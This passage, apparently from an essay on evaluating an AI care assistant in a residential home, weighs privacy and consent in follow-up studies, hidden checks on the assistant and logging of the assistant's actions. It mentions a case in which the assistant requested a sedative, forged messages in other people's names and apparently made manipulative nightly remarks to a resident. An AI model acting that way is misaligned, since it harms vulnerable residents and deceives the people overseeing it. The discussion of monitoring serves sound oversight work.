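Anderson and colleagues take the privacy objection seriously and propose opt-in follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already train systems on measures such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking the long-term results. This point is a fair reply to someone who thinks the present arrangement is private, but it doesn't answer a resident who would rather have no assistant. People who opt in may also differ from those who don't, so the results may not apply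 to residents who refuse.

Consent is especially awkward when a measurement is hidden from the assistant. The resident ought to know that a psychologist's questions serve as a check on the assistant, but she may then tell the assistant. A resident with severe dementia may be unable to consent, and a relative would have to decide for her. Repeated blood tests for drugs she probably hasn't taken would be an imposition on any resident.

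The home can intrude less on the resident's privacy by monitoring the assistant more closely than it monitors her. A log of the assistant's drug requests, file edits and messages sent in other people's names would reveal much less about her private life than a microphone in her room. The log would show the sedative request and the forged messages, but not the nightly remarks about her son, which a reviewer could find only by reading what the assistant said to her.
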